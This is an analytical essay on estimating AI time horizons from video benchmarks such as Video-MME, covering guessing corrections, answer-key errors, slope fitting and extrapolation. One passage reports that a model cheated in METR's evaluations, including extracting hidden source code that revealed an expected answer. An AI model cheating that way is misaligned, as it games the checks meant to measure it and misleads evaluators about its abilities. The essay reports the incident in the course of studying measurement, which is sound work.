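Answer options also save people time, even when they don't hint at the answer. Suppose the question is how many times someone opens the fridge, and the options are 1, 2, 4 and 7. A viewer who has counted five openings can stop, because only 7 is left. Without options, they would have to watch to the end. Human times measured with options therefore can't be used for an open-ended version of the same benchmark. The question may also take longer to answer if the options are closer together.

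### Allowing for lucky guesses

The earlier estimates of how many answers people and models know assumed that they either know an answer or pick evenly among the options. If c is the chance level and p is a model's accuracy, the share of answers it knows is then

k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A model that scores 70% on 100 four-option questions would be answering 60 without guessing and getting 10 of the other 40 right by chance. By the same arithmetic, a model that scores 50% answers only a third of the questions without guessing, and it has to score 62.5% to reach half. Guessing changes where a model reaches 50% success, so METR includes the chance level in the curve it fits to multiple-choice benchmarks.

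Correcting for guessing on four-option questions makes every difference between scores a third larger. The drop in Gemini's score from short to long Video-MME videos grows from 14.3 points to 19.1 without subtitles and from 7.1 to 9.5 with them, so subtitles still halve the drop.

The correction also gives a rough idea of how much the transcript and the frames overlap. After correction, Qwen3-VL-4B could answer 49% of the questions from the transcript, 51% from 256 frames and 64% from both. If the questions it could answer with both sources were exactly those it could answer with at least one, then it could answer about 35% from either source alone, 13% only from the transcript and 15% only from the frames. These shares are approximate because some questions will need both sources together. But they suggest that the transcript alone was enough for most of the questions the model could answer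 from the frames.

The weak point is the assumption that a model guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing right, so a score of 70% would mean that it knows only 40% of the answers. A blind baseline can replace 1/n as the chance level, but it can be too low for the model that screened the questions, as Gemini's result on Video-MME shows. Some blind answers also come from knowledge instead of luck, so subtracting them removes questions that the model can answer without guessing. Questions that let people select several options need a different chance level. DataVista mixes these with single-answer questions, and random selection scores 20.8%.

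### Wrong answer keys

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a person or model that finds every true answer scores only 90%. Wrong keys cost a strong model more than a weak one, because a model that knows the true answer always loses the point, while one that guesses still matches the key a quarter of the time. If e is the share of wrong keys and k the share of true answers a model knows, its expected score on four-option questions is

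p = k(1 − e) + (1 − k)/4

Suppose a model can answer 90% of the questions about short videos and 50% of those about long ones, and picks at random from four options on the rest. With a perfect answer key, it would score 92.5% and 62.5%, a gap of 30 points. If 10% of the key's answers were wrong for both groups, it would score 83.5% and 57.5%, a gap of 26 points. Errors spread evenly across video lengths therefore make the drop in accuracy on longer videos look a little smaller.

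Answer-key errors that become more common with video length can make a model seem worse at long videos when it isn't. An annotator who writes that a guest appears twice in an hour-long programme may have missed a third appearance, which is much less likely in a one-minute clip. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong for short videos and 12% for long ones. A model that knows 90% of the answers in both splits, and guesses among four options on the rest, would score 90.7% on short videos and 81.7% on long ones, a nine-point drop caused entirely by the wrong keys.

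Wrong answer keys become a bigger problem as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 15% of Video-MME wrong. If 5% of the keys were wrong, they would account for roughly a third of its misses, and those misses would be no help in identifying which videos are hard for the model. METR wanted to check for a similar problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where o3-mini had a surprisingly long horizon and its accuracy depended only weakly on how long the questions take humans. METR listed wrong labels as one possible cause.

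The effect on human times is smaller. Dividing people's average time by a success rate of 90% instead of 100% makes it 11% longer, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about how people search. Leaving out failed attempts would distort the times for individual questions more. If the answer key is wrong, everyone who found the true answer would count as a failure, and only the times of people whose wrong answer matched the key would remain.

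Answer keys are hard to check. For EgoSchema, annotators confirmed that each marked answer was correct and the other four were wrong, and discarded questions that failed. Yet people who took the test without a time limit agreed with the key only about three quarters of the time. Most of the disagreement is probably due to people's mistakes on vague questions. But some keys may also be wrong, because the annotators knew which answer was supposed to be right, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to choose it from five.

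Independent answers are a better check. On DataVista, two people who had neither written nor reviewed a question answered it separately. They averaged 91.7% accuracy and gave the same answer 88.6% of the time. These figures imply that both people disagreed with the answer key on at least 2.6% of the questions, compared with about 0.7% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some of those questions may be hard, but where both people chose the same answer and the key has a different one, someone should watch the video again.

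## Turning accuracy scores into a time horizon

METR used two methods to fit the time-horizon curve in its July 2025 comparison of domains, because many benchmarks have far less published detail than its own software tests. Both methods need a value for the curve's slope. On Video-MME, the slope was so small that METR left the benchmark out of its main results.

### The curve

For a question that takes people a time t, the probability that a model answers correctly is

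P = c + (1 − c) × 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where c is the chance level, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The fraction is the share of answers the model knows, and the terms with c allow for lucky guesses. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. On four-option questions, that means a score of 62.5%.

Kwa and colleagues left out the chance level in the original software study, where only some of the shortest tasks were multiple choice. They say this affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. For the wider comparison, METR set the chance level c to 1/n for questions with n options and to zero for free-response questions. For AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000.

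The slope β is easiest to read in terms of odds, the probability that a model can answer a question without guessing divided by the probability that it can't. Each doubling of human time divides the odds by exp(β). If a model can answer 80% of ten-minute questions without guessing, its odds are 4 to 1. With a slope of 0.6, its odds for 20-minute questions are 2.2 to 1, so it can answer 69% of them without guessing. With a slope of 0.25, it can answer 76%.

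Slopes from different METR publications aren't always in the same unit. The formula in a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) uses natural logarithms, which makes the number for the same slope 1.44 times as large. The 2025 comparison must use doublings, because METR equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling, and exp(0.25) is 1.28. The horizons for 80% success are also consistent with a slope measured per doubling. At 0.6 per doubling, a model's 80% horizon should be a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter.

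### Fitting scores from several splits

If a benchmark has scores for individual tasks or for groups of tasks, METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the pair of values that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. For each model, the fit maximises the sum over all groups of

n × [S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)]

where n is the number of questions in the group, S is the share the model got right and P is the share the curve predicts. A prediction of 95% for a group where the model scored 60% lowers the sum a great deal, and a prediction of 62% hardly lowers it.

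Video-MME's three length splits are enough for this. After correction for guessing, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores without subtitles imply that the odds of its knowing an answer were 3.1 to 1 on short videos and 1.3 to 1 on long ones. The long videos are 4.9 doublings longer, so the slope is

β = ln(3.1/1.3) / 4.9 ≈ 0.18

The odds of a correct answer are 1.3 on the long split and have to fall to 1, or 50% accuracy, to reach the horizon. At this slope, that takes about one and a half more doublings of video length, which puts the horizon at about 116 minutes. This calculation treats every video in a split as having the average length and, like METR's comparison, uses video length as human time. The curve was drawn to pass through the short and long scores, and it predicts 74.4% for the medium split, almost exactly the real score.

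### Fitting a single overall score

An overall percentage can't determine both h and β, because a short horizon with a flat curve can give the same average as a longer one with a steep curve. When only the overall percentage is available, METR fixes β at about 0.6, its average on the software tasks. It then adjusts the horizon h until the average accuracy the curve predicts over all the tasks matches the real score.

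The calculation is short if all tasks have the same length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85% on Video-MME. With four options, the share of answers it knew was (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75, or 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The number of doublings between the typical task and the horizon is

log₂ h − log₂ t = ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3

so the horizon is about five times the typical task length. Video-MME's videos average 17 minutes, which gives 84 minutes. Without the allowance for guessing, the result would be 126.

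This is a reconstruction of the 80 minutes on Kwa's corrected chart, and the close match doesn't prove that he calculated it this way. Averaging the predictions over the three splits, as METR's published method would, gives about 62 minutes, because two thirds of the questions are about videos shorter than 17 minutes. If the slope were 0.5, the same averaging would give 80 minutes. In all these versions, a slope from outside the video benchmark determines how far the horizon is from the lengths of the videos the model was tested on.

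The result also depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Suppose a model scored 85% on four-option questions in both LongVideoBench and LVBench. The shortcut would give it a horizon of 39 minutes on LongVideoBench and five and a half hours on LVBench, using the average video lengths in *Meta-Video* (2026), a paper on standardising video evaluation. That gap would be reasonable if LVBench's longer videos made its questions harder. Otherwise, the horizon mostly reflects the length of the videos the developers collected.

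METR tested the fixed-slope method on its software tasks. The resulting horizons were always within a factor of two of those from a full fit, and usually within 25%. METR warns that errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. In its March 2026 note, it also found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen families of software tasks better than separate slopes did. This is a good reason to share a slope between models on the same tasks, but it doesn't justify using a software slope for video.

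The borrowed slope can fit badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% overall, and with β fixed at 0.6 the search over the three splits gives it a horizon of 23 minutes, a fifth of the 116 minutes from the full fit.

| Length split | Real accuracy | Fitted slope of 0.18, horizon 116 min | Borrowed slope of 0.6, horizon 23 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 81.7% | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| Medium | 74.3% | 74.4% | 77.6% |
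| Long | 67.4% | 67.4% | 53.3% |

Both curves average 75%, so distinguishing them requires the scores for each video length, not just the overall score. The curve with the borrowed slope is off by 12 percentage points on short videos and 14 on long ones.

A borrowed slope also distorts estimates of growth, because a flatter slope turns the same gain in accuracy into a larger gain in task length. GPT-4V scored 59.9% overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0%. If every video had the same length, that rise would correspond to a horizon 2.6 times as long at a slope of 0.6, and about 25 times as long at 0.18.

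### Why METR left Video-MME out

METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. Below that value, doubling the human time changes the odds of success by less than a factor of 1.28, which METR considers too weak a relationship for a horizon to mean much.

The scores that Fu and colleagues published for 13 models show that Video-MME clearly fails this test. Slopes calculated from the short and long splits, without subtitles and with the same correction for guessing, range from 0.08 for Qwen-VL-Max to 0.29 for ST-LLM. Eleven of the 13 are below 0.25. The exceptions, ST-LLM and VideoChat2, scored 31% and 33% on long videos, so close to the 25% expected from guessing that a difference of a point or two in accuracy changes the slope noticeably.

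Gemini 1.5 Pro's slope of 0.18 is weak, but the decline is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 900 questions per split, the slope's standard error is about 0.03 if we treat the questions as independent. The slope is still well below the cut-off of 0.25. To reach the cut-off with the same score on short videos, Gemini would have had to score below 61% on the long ones instead of 67%. At the software slope of 0.6, it would have scored 35%.

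The cut-off of 0.25 is a judgement about usefulness, but Video-MME would also have failed at 0.2 or 0.3, since nine of the 13 slopes are below 0.2. METR also had no split scores for newer models, because the public leaderboard it used had not added frontier models since Gemini 1.5. It therefore could not run the full fit for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model at the centre of the dispute over the preliminary chart. METR suggests that for benchmarks like Video-MME, reporting the percentage score may be more informative than giving a horizon.

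### Slopes on other benchmarks

Software and video differ by more than a factor of three in slope, and some benchmarks have steeper slopes than either.

| Benchmark | Source of the task lengths | Relationship with model success | What METR did |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Mostly timed people | Slope about 0.6 on average | Used as the reference |
| LiveCodeBench | Kwa's own typical times | Much steeper, about 1.4 | Kept |
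| GPQA Diamond | Experts' recorded times | Strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kept, without the models whose slopes were too low |
| Video-MME | Video length | 0.08 to 0.29 in the 2024 scores | Excluded |
| SWE-Lancer | Price of the job, instead of time | No significant correlation for o1 | Advised against a horizon |

The slope for LiveCodeBench is inferred from a remark by METR. Kwa estimated that easy, medium and hard problems typically take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his own practice for job interviews. METR calculated that hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times, for the slope to fall to that of the software tasks. Five times is 2.3 doublings and 40 times is 5.3, so the measured slope must be about 2.3 times the software tasks' slope of 0.6, or about 1.4.

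METR considers a 40-fold difference unlikely. The steep slope helps in fitting a horizon because it makes the point where the curve crosses 50% easy to locate. But when METR pretended to have only overall scores for LiveCodeBench and assumed a borrowed slope of 0.6, o4-mini's high scores produced much longer horizons than the full fit gave, and the growth trend looked too steep.

The stronger the model, the less its accuracy on GPQA Diamond falls as questions take experts longer, and the best models' curves are nearly flat. METR reports the same pattern on Video-MME as models approach the benchmark's ceiling. The 2024 scores don't show it yet, since the five strongest models have an average slope of 0.19 and the other eight 0.18. On METR's software tasks, LiveCodeBench and a mock version of AIME, slopes are similar for weak and strong models, which makes time horizons easier to compare over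 time.

SWE-Lancer is the more surprising failure, because its jobs require similar skills to METR's software tasks, where human time predicts success well. METR concludes that a "task value horizon" would probably be meaningless, and recommends tracking the share of the money a model would have earned, or its average score. Both SWE-Lancer and Video-MME are plotted against a stand-in for human time, which may be why the line is flat.

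### What a wrong time scale does

If video length is a poor measure of human time, the fitted slope and horizon will both be wrong, and we can work out by how much for simple kinds of error. Let x be the video length and suppose that human time is

t = a × x^γ

where a and γ are constants. If γ is 1, human time is a fixed fraction of video length. If γ is less than 1, people need proportionally less time for longer videos, as they would if they watched short clips in full and searched long ones.

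Taking logarithms gives log₂ t = log₂ a + γ log₂ x. Let h be the horizon fitted to video lengths and β the slope. The exponent in the curve can then be rewritten in terms of human time:

β(log₂ h − log₂ x) = (β/γ) × (log₂(a × h^γ) − log₂ t)

The right-hand side is the same curve with slope β/γ and horizon a × h^γ. It predicts the same accuracy for every question, and only the labels on the time axis have changed.

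When γ is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, so the slope and the doubling time stay the same. METR makes this kind of correction on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. People succeeded at 72.36% of its tasks, so METR divides every task time by 0.7236, which makes all the horizons 38% longer.

When γ isn't 1, the growth rate also changes. Each doubling of h adds γ doublings to the horizon in human time, so a doubling time of D becomes D/γ. Suppose human time is the square root of video length, with both measured in minutes. A one-minute clip then takes a person one minute, and an hour-long video takes 7.7 minutes, which is within Greenblatt's range of 5 to 10. Gemini 1.5 Pro's horizon falls from 116 minutes to about 11, and its slope doubles from 0.18 to 0.35, well above METR's cut-off. If the horizon in video length doubled every four months, the horizon in human time would double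 every eight.

Kwa and colleagues found a real example of this in SWE-bench Verified, whose time bands are annotators' estimates. For the easiest band, under 15 minutes, they used a typical time of 3.9 minutes, but contractors averaged 33 minutes on four of its tasks. For the band from one to four hours, they used 120 minutes, and contractors averaged 132 minutes on two tasks. The two bands are 4.9 doublings apart by the estimates but only 2.0 by the contractors' times, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.4.

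Horizons doubled about every 70 days on the annotators' scale. Dividing by 0.4 gives roughly 170 days, much closer to the 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Six timed tasks are far too few for a precise correction, but they suggest a distorted scale could account for most of the difference. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the shorter doubling time to underestimates on easy tasks.

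Correcting for human failures can also stretch the time scale. For the mock AIME, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then divided each time by a strong contestant's estimated success rate, which ranged from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. This widened the range from a factor of five to a factor of 49, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. If the correction grew evenly with question length, γ would be about 2.4, and the reported doubling time of roughly three months would have been about seven months without the correction. The estimated speed of progress on a benchmark can therefore depend as much on how researchers treat human failures as on how the models perform.

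These results apply only when researchers fit the slope. If they fix it at 0.6, stretching or compressing the time scale hardly changes the doubling time, because the number of doublings between two models is then the difference in their log-odds divided by 0.6, whatever the human times are. Any apparent robustness to errors in human time therefore comes from the assumed slope.

### Could Video-MME pass with real human times?

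The earlier assumptions about how people search a video give several possible time scales for Video-MME. Every row below uses the same Gemini 1.5 Pro accuracy without subtitles, and only the human times differ.

| How people answer | Human time, short / long split | Doublings | Gemini's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the whole video at normal speed | 1.3 / 41 min | 4.9 | 0.18 |
| Count something over the whole video at double speed | 1.2 / 21 min | 4.2 | 0.21 |
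| Search for and watch the median amount of evidence | 0.9 / 12 min | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| Find one brief event | 1.1 / 3.1 min | 1.5 | 0.57 |

If most questions were about brief events, video would have nearly the same slope as software. If people needed the median amount of evidence, video would still narrowly miss the cut-off. With subtitles, and using Kwa's estimate that a long video with a searchable transcript takes three minutes, the slope would be about 0.28.

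Gemini 1.5 Pro's slope is the median of the 13, so the benchmark passes if that slope reaches 0.25. It does if people take less than about 11 times as long to answer questions about long videos as questions about short ones. The long videos themselves are 31 times as long as the short ones. If a question about a short clip takes about a minute, the limit for long videos is about 11 minutes, and Greenblatt's range is well below that. Using his human times would then partly answer his other objection, that the slope is weak.

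METR was right to exclude Video-MME given the data it had, because it could only measure the slope against video length. But the calculation shows that the exclusion is weak evidence about how long humans take. A modest timing study, with perhaps 50 questions from each of the short and long splits, could show whether the ratio is above or below 11. To estimate the slope properly, researchers would also need times for individual questions.

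### Random errors flatten the slope

Times for individual questions are noisy. The same question can look short or long depending on whether the person being timed finds the right scene at once or misses it twice. This noise puts some easy questions among the long ones and some hard questions among the short ones, so accuracy appears to depend less on time than it really does.

For a straight-line fit, random error multiplies the slope by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true times on the logarithmic scale and E is the variance of the error. The formula is only approximate for a logistic curve, but it shows why the range of task lengths matters. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts at its software tasks are within about a factor of three of the true length, which implies a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings. Its tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, or nearly 17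 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, this much error would flatten the slope by about 5%. Similarly, in a note for METR on the method's limits, Kwa (2026) reports that adding random noise to the human times had minimal effect on the results.

A video benchmark has much less room for error. Suppose its questions take people between one and 16 minutes, spread evenly over those four doublings, and the true slope is 0.4. With one timed attempt per question and the same amount of noise as in software, the measured slope would be about 0.2, and the benchmark would fail METR's test even though human time predicts difficulty quite well. METR found that 80% of the estimates it made without timing anyone were within a factor of four, and errors of that size would reduce the measured slope to about 0.15. Timing four people on each question and taking the geometric mean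 would raise the measured slope to about 0.32.

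## Extrapolating beyond the longest videos tested

No video in Video-MME lasts more than an hour, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still answers about two thirds of the questions in the long split correctly. To estimate the video length at which it would fail half the time, researchers have to extend the fitted curve to lengths beyond those tested. METR did this briefly when explaining why the benchmark was unsuitable, and estimated that Gemini's accuracy would drop below 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long. However, the same model's estimated horizon was 116 minutes using the curve that allows for lucky guesses.

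### Four horizons for one model

Both figures follow from the scores that Fu and colleagues published. The raw percentages reproduce METR's estimate. An accuracy of 81.7% on short videos means odds of 4.5 to 1, and 67.4% on long ones means odds of 2.1 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds falls from 1.50 to 0.73 over 4.9 doublings of video length, or by 0.156 per doubling. It reaches zero, which is even odds, after another 4.7 doublings. Those doublings multiply the long split's average of 41 minutes by about 25, which gives 1,036 minutes.

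Allowing for guesses and giving the model subtitles both change the result. The table shows the horizons, in minutes of video, for all four combinations.

| Calculation | Slope | Doublings past the long split | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without subtitles, raw accuracy | 0.156 | 4.7 | 1,036 min (17 hours) |
| Without subtitles, allowing for guesses | 0.176 | 1.5 | 116 min |
| With subtitles, raw accuracy | 0.094 | 13.1 | about 352,000 min (8 months) |
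| With subtitles, allowing for guesses | 0.102 | 8.2 | about 12,300 min (8.6 days) |

The longest of these horizons is about 3,000 times the shortest. If human time grew only with the square root of video length, the horizons would range from 11 minutes to 10 hours, still a factor of 55.

Allowing for guesses lowers the time horizon from 1,036 to 116 minutes, mostly because it changes what counts as success. At 116 minutes, raw accuracy falls to 62.5%, not 50%. The raw curve passes 62.5% at almost the same point, 107 minutes. Even for ten-hour videos, the two curves predict accuracies of 53% and 55%, and telling them apart would take more than 3,000 questions. Which horizon to use therefore depends on whether lucky guesses should count as successes.

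All four horizons are extrapolations from a line through two points, and a line can always be drawn through two points. The medium split provides a partial check, and all four curves predict its scores to within 0.3 points. But this only supports the curves between 1 and 41 minutes. A model in which accuracy falls by 2.9 points with each doubling would fit the three scores without subtitles almost as well, and it would reach 50% at about 2,600 minutes instead of 1,036.

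Even if the curve had the right shape, the horizon would be very uncertain because of sampling error. If we treat the 900 questions in each split as independent and allow for guessing, the 95% range for the horizon is about one to six hours without subtitles and 16 hours to roughly 50 years with them. The true ranges are probably wider, because each video has three questions, so the questions aren't fully independent.

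### High scores and flat slopes

The instability follows from the formula for the horizon. If all the tested videos have the same length t, then

h = t × 2^(logit(s)/β)

where s is the accuracy after allowing for guesses, β is the slope per doubling, and logit(s) is ln(s/(1 − s)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The power of two is the multiplier that takes us from the tested length to the horizon.

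| s (raw score with four options) | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (70%) | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.80 (85%) | 5.0 | 47 | 600 |
| 0.90 (92.5%) | 13 | 440 | 26,000 |
| 0.95 (96.3%) | 30 | 3,500 | 810,000 |

Halving the slope squares the multiplier. A multiplier of 5 becomes 25, but a multiplier of 600 becomes 360,000, so the same proportional error in the slope changes the estimate far more when the slope is already low. High scores add to the uncertainty because the odds change quickly near 100%. At a slope of 0.15, raising the raw score from 85% to 86% multiplies the horizon by about 1.5, while raising it from 96.3% to 97.3% multiplies it by 4.5.

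The horizon estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 85% on the whole benchmark, depends heavily on the slope used. With the software slope of 0.6, averaging the predictions over the three splits gave a horizon of 62 minutes. If we use Gemini 1.5 Pro's slope without subtitles instead, the same method gives 36 hours, and its slope with subtitles gives 72 days. Kwa withdrew his original estimate of 83 hours because of a unit error, but estimates this strange can also result from correct arithmetic.

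Weak models can have the opposite problem, with horizons shorter than the average video in the short split, which lasts about 80 seconds. Qwen-VL-Max and InternVL-Chat-V1.5 scored 51.3% and 50.7% overall without subtitles. After allowing for guesses, their horizons are under four seconds and 49 seconds, respectively. Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy barely changes with video length, so its curve has to be extended to much shorter videos to reach 62.5%. The shortest video in the benchmark lasts 11 seconds, and nobody could read the question and options in four seconds.

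### How well software horizons hold up

METR's software suite is a useful comparison because it has most of what Video-MME lacks: timed human attempts, a steeper slope and about 230 tasks that range from one second to 30 hours. But few of its tasks are near the top of that range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

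A March 2026 analysis by METR shows how sensitive the results had become. Most of its examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7.2 |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
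| Use another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treat all tasks over eight hours as eight-hour tasks | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Opus 4.6 falls by roughly 25–40%, with great uncertainty |

Most of these changes stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. For example, nearly all of the public tasks' effect comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at that kind of optimisation work.

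Counting short tasks that a model failed as successes shortens its estimated horizon, which is counterintuitive. METR attributes this to the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model occasionally fails one, the fitted slope becomes shallower, and the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Tasks much longer than 30 hours could correct this, but the suite has none.

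This problem is worse on Video-MME. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored two points lower on short videos with subtitles and the same on long ones, its horizon after correcting for guessing would have risen from 8.6 days to 109 days. A few errors in the answer key for short videos could therefore make a model appear able to handle videos 13 times as long.

Scoring decisions can matter as much as the curve. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways.

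| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. The middle row is closest to the situation with video, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper limit then rose to more than five years of full-time work. Video-MME has no such data for strong models, because none of its groups of videos is long enough to reach those models' 50% horizons.

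Another assumption behind the horizon is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

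Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the fits nearly coincide for the strongest models. The spline therefore corrects the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values. They also warn that the curve could have another flat or steep stretch beyond the data, so tasks longer than today's may not follow the same line.

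If difficulty stayed flat for a stretch just past the longest videos in Video-MME, the extrapolated horizon would be much longer. Suppose questions got no harder between one hour and 15 hours of video, a range proportionally as wide as the flat stretch in software, and then got harder at the old rate. Gemini's horizon without subtitles would be 29 hours instead of 116 minutes, even though its benchmark scores would all be the same.

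### One unit of time for different kinds of work

A more basic objection is that minutes of human work may not be a meaningful unit of AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "this model was a big leap" require an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, because each measures a related quantity that may stretch or compress differences in capability. The flat region in the software data is an example, since a tenfold increase in the horizon meant less improvement there than elsewhere.

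On Video-MME, small differences in score correspond to even larger differences in horizon. With subtitles and a correction for guessing, GPT-4o has a horizon of about 9 hours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is 22 times as long. Yet Gemini scored only 1.7 points higher on short videos and 5.3 points higher on long ones, and the fitted curves predict a gap of 8 points on nine-hour videos. With the software slope, the same ratio of horizons would mean that the stronger model completes about 94% of the tasks on which the weaker one succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian consider a jump in the horizon misleading in cases like Video-MME, and they cite METR's video results as an earlier example of human time failing to predict success.

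One participant in the discussion of *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that people want to know when AI will acquire particular skills, such as inventing new science, and that a trend measured on other tasks may not predict this. METR's November 2026 update gives this worry some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

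In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolated horizons with company data on real research work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for problems such as ambiguous instructions. Horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from the choice of people used as a reference. Naam notes that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses, but a factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold difference. No comparable data exist for video, so nobody knows how a horizon from benchmark questions relates to work such as reviewing recorded meetings for an employer.

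Kwa does not claim that an hour means the same thing in every domain. He co-wrote METR's comparison of domains, in which METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Models' horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Measuring tasks in human time makes these growth rates comparable, even if an hour means different things in different domains. But this only works if human time predicts difficulty within each domain, which METR could not show for video.

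### Is the trend more reliable than a single horizon?

Kwa defends the method based more on the trend than on any one value. In his January 2026 note for METR, he writes that many people overstate the precision of the measurements but that he still believes in the core results. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, so even a twofold error in one model's horizon would not hide the growth. The comparison of domains rests on a similar argument, that individual benchmark results are noisy but together point to a similar trend.

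For software, this defence holds up well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, varied the treatment of human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and correcting them could change the doubling time.

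Nguyen and Fithian found further support for the trend. Their method also estimates each model's ability on a scale that isn't measured in minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's chart may track software ability well even where the conversion to human time is inaccurate.

The same test on video gives a very different result. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without subtitles, and each set of scores can be analysed with or without the allowance for guesses, which gives four estimates of the growth between the two models. If the trend is reliable, the four estimates should be similar.

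| Calculation | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without subtitles, raw accuracy | 79 min | 1,036 min | 13 times | 3.7 |
| Without subtitles, allowing for guesses | 7 min | 116 min | 17 times | 4.1 |
| With subtitles, raw accuracy | 152 min | 352,000 min | 2,300 times | 11.2 |
| With subtitles, allowing for guesses | 13 min | 12,300 min | 960 times | 9.9 |

Gemini is ahead in every row, but the growth rate depends on the calculation. If the two models had come out a year apart, the horizon would have doubled every 98 days by the first calculation and every 33 days by the third.

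The defence fails here because the errors differ between the models. Subtitles flatten Gemini's curve much more than GPT-4V's. After allowing for guessing, Gemini's slope drops from 0.18 to 0.10, while GPT-4V's stays between 0.18 and 0.19. With the same allowance, GPT-4V's horizon lies within the tested video lengths, and subtitles only double it. Gemini's lies beyond them, and subtitles make it more than 100 times as long.

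Giving the models a common slope would make the estimated growth less sensitive to whether subtitles are included, but the estimate would depend on a slope that Video-MME can't determine precisely. Under the earlier shortcut, which treats all the videos as equally long, subtitles raise the ratio of Gemini's horizon to GPT-4V's only from 2.6 to 3.4 at the software slope of 0.6, and from 25 to 59 at a slope of 0.18.

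With better data, the defence could work for video too. The data would need to cover many models tested under one condition, on videos long enough that the best models score below 62.5%. It would also need to include human completion times, because an error that changes with task length, like the one ErnestScribbler could not test, is especially likely when video length is used instead.

### Reporting accuracy by evidence length

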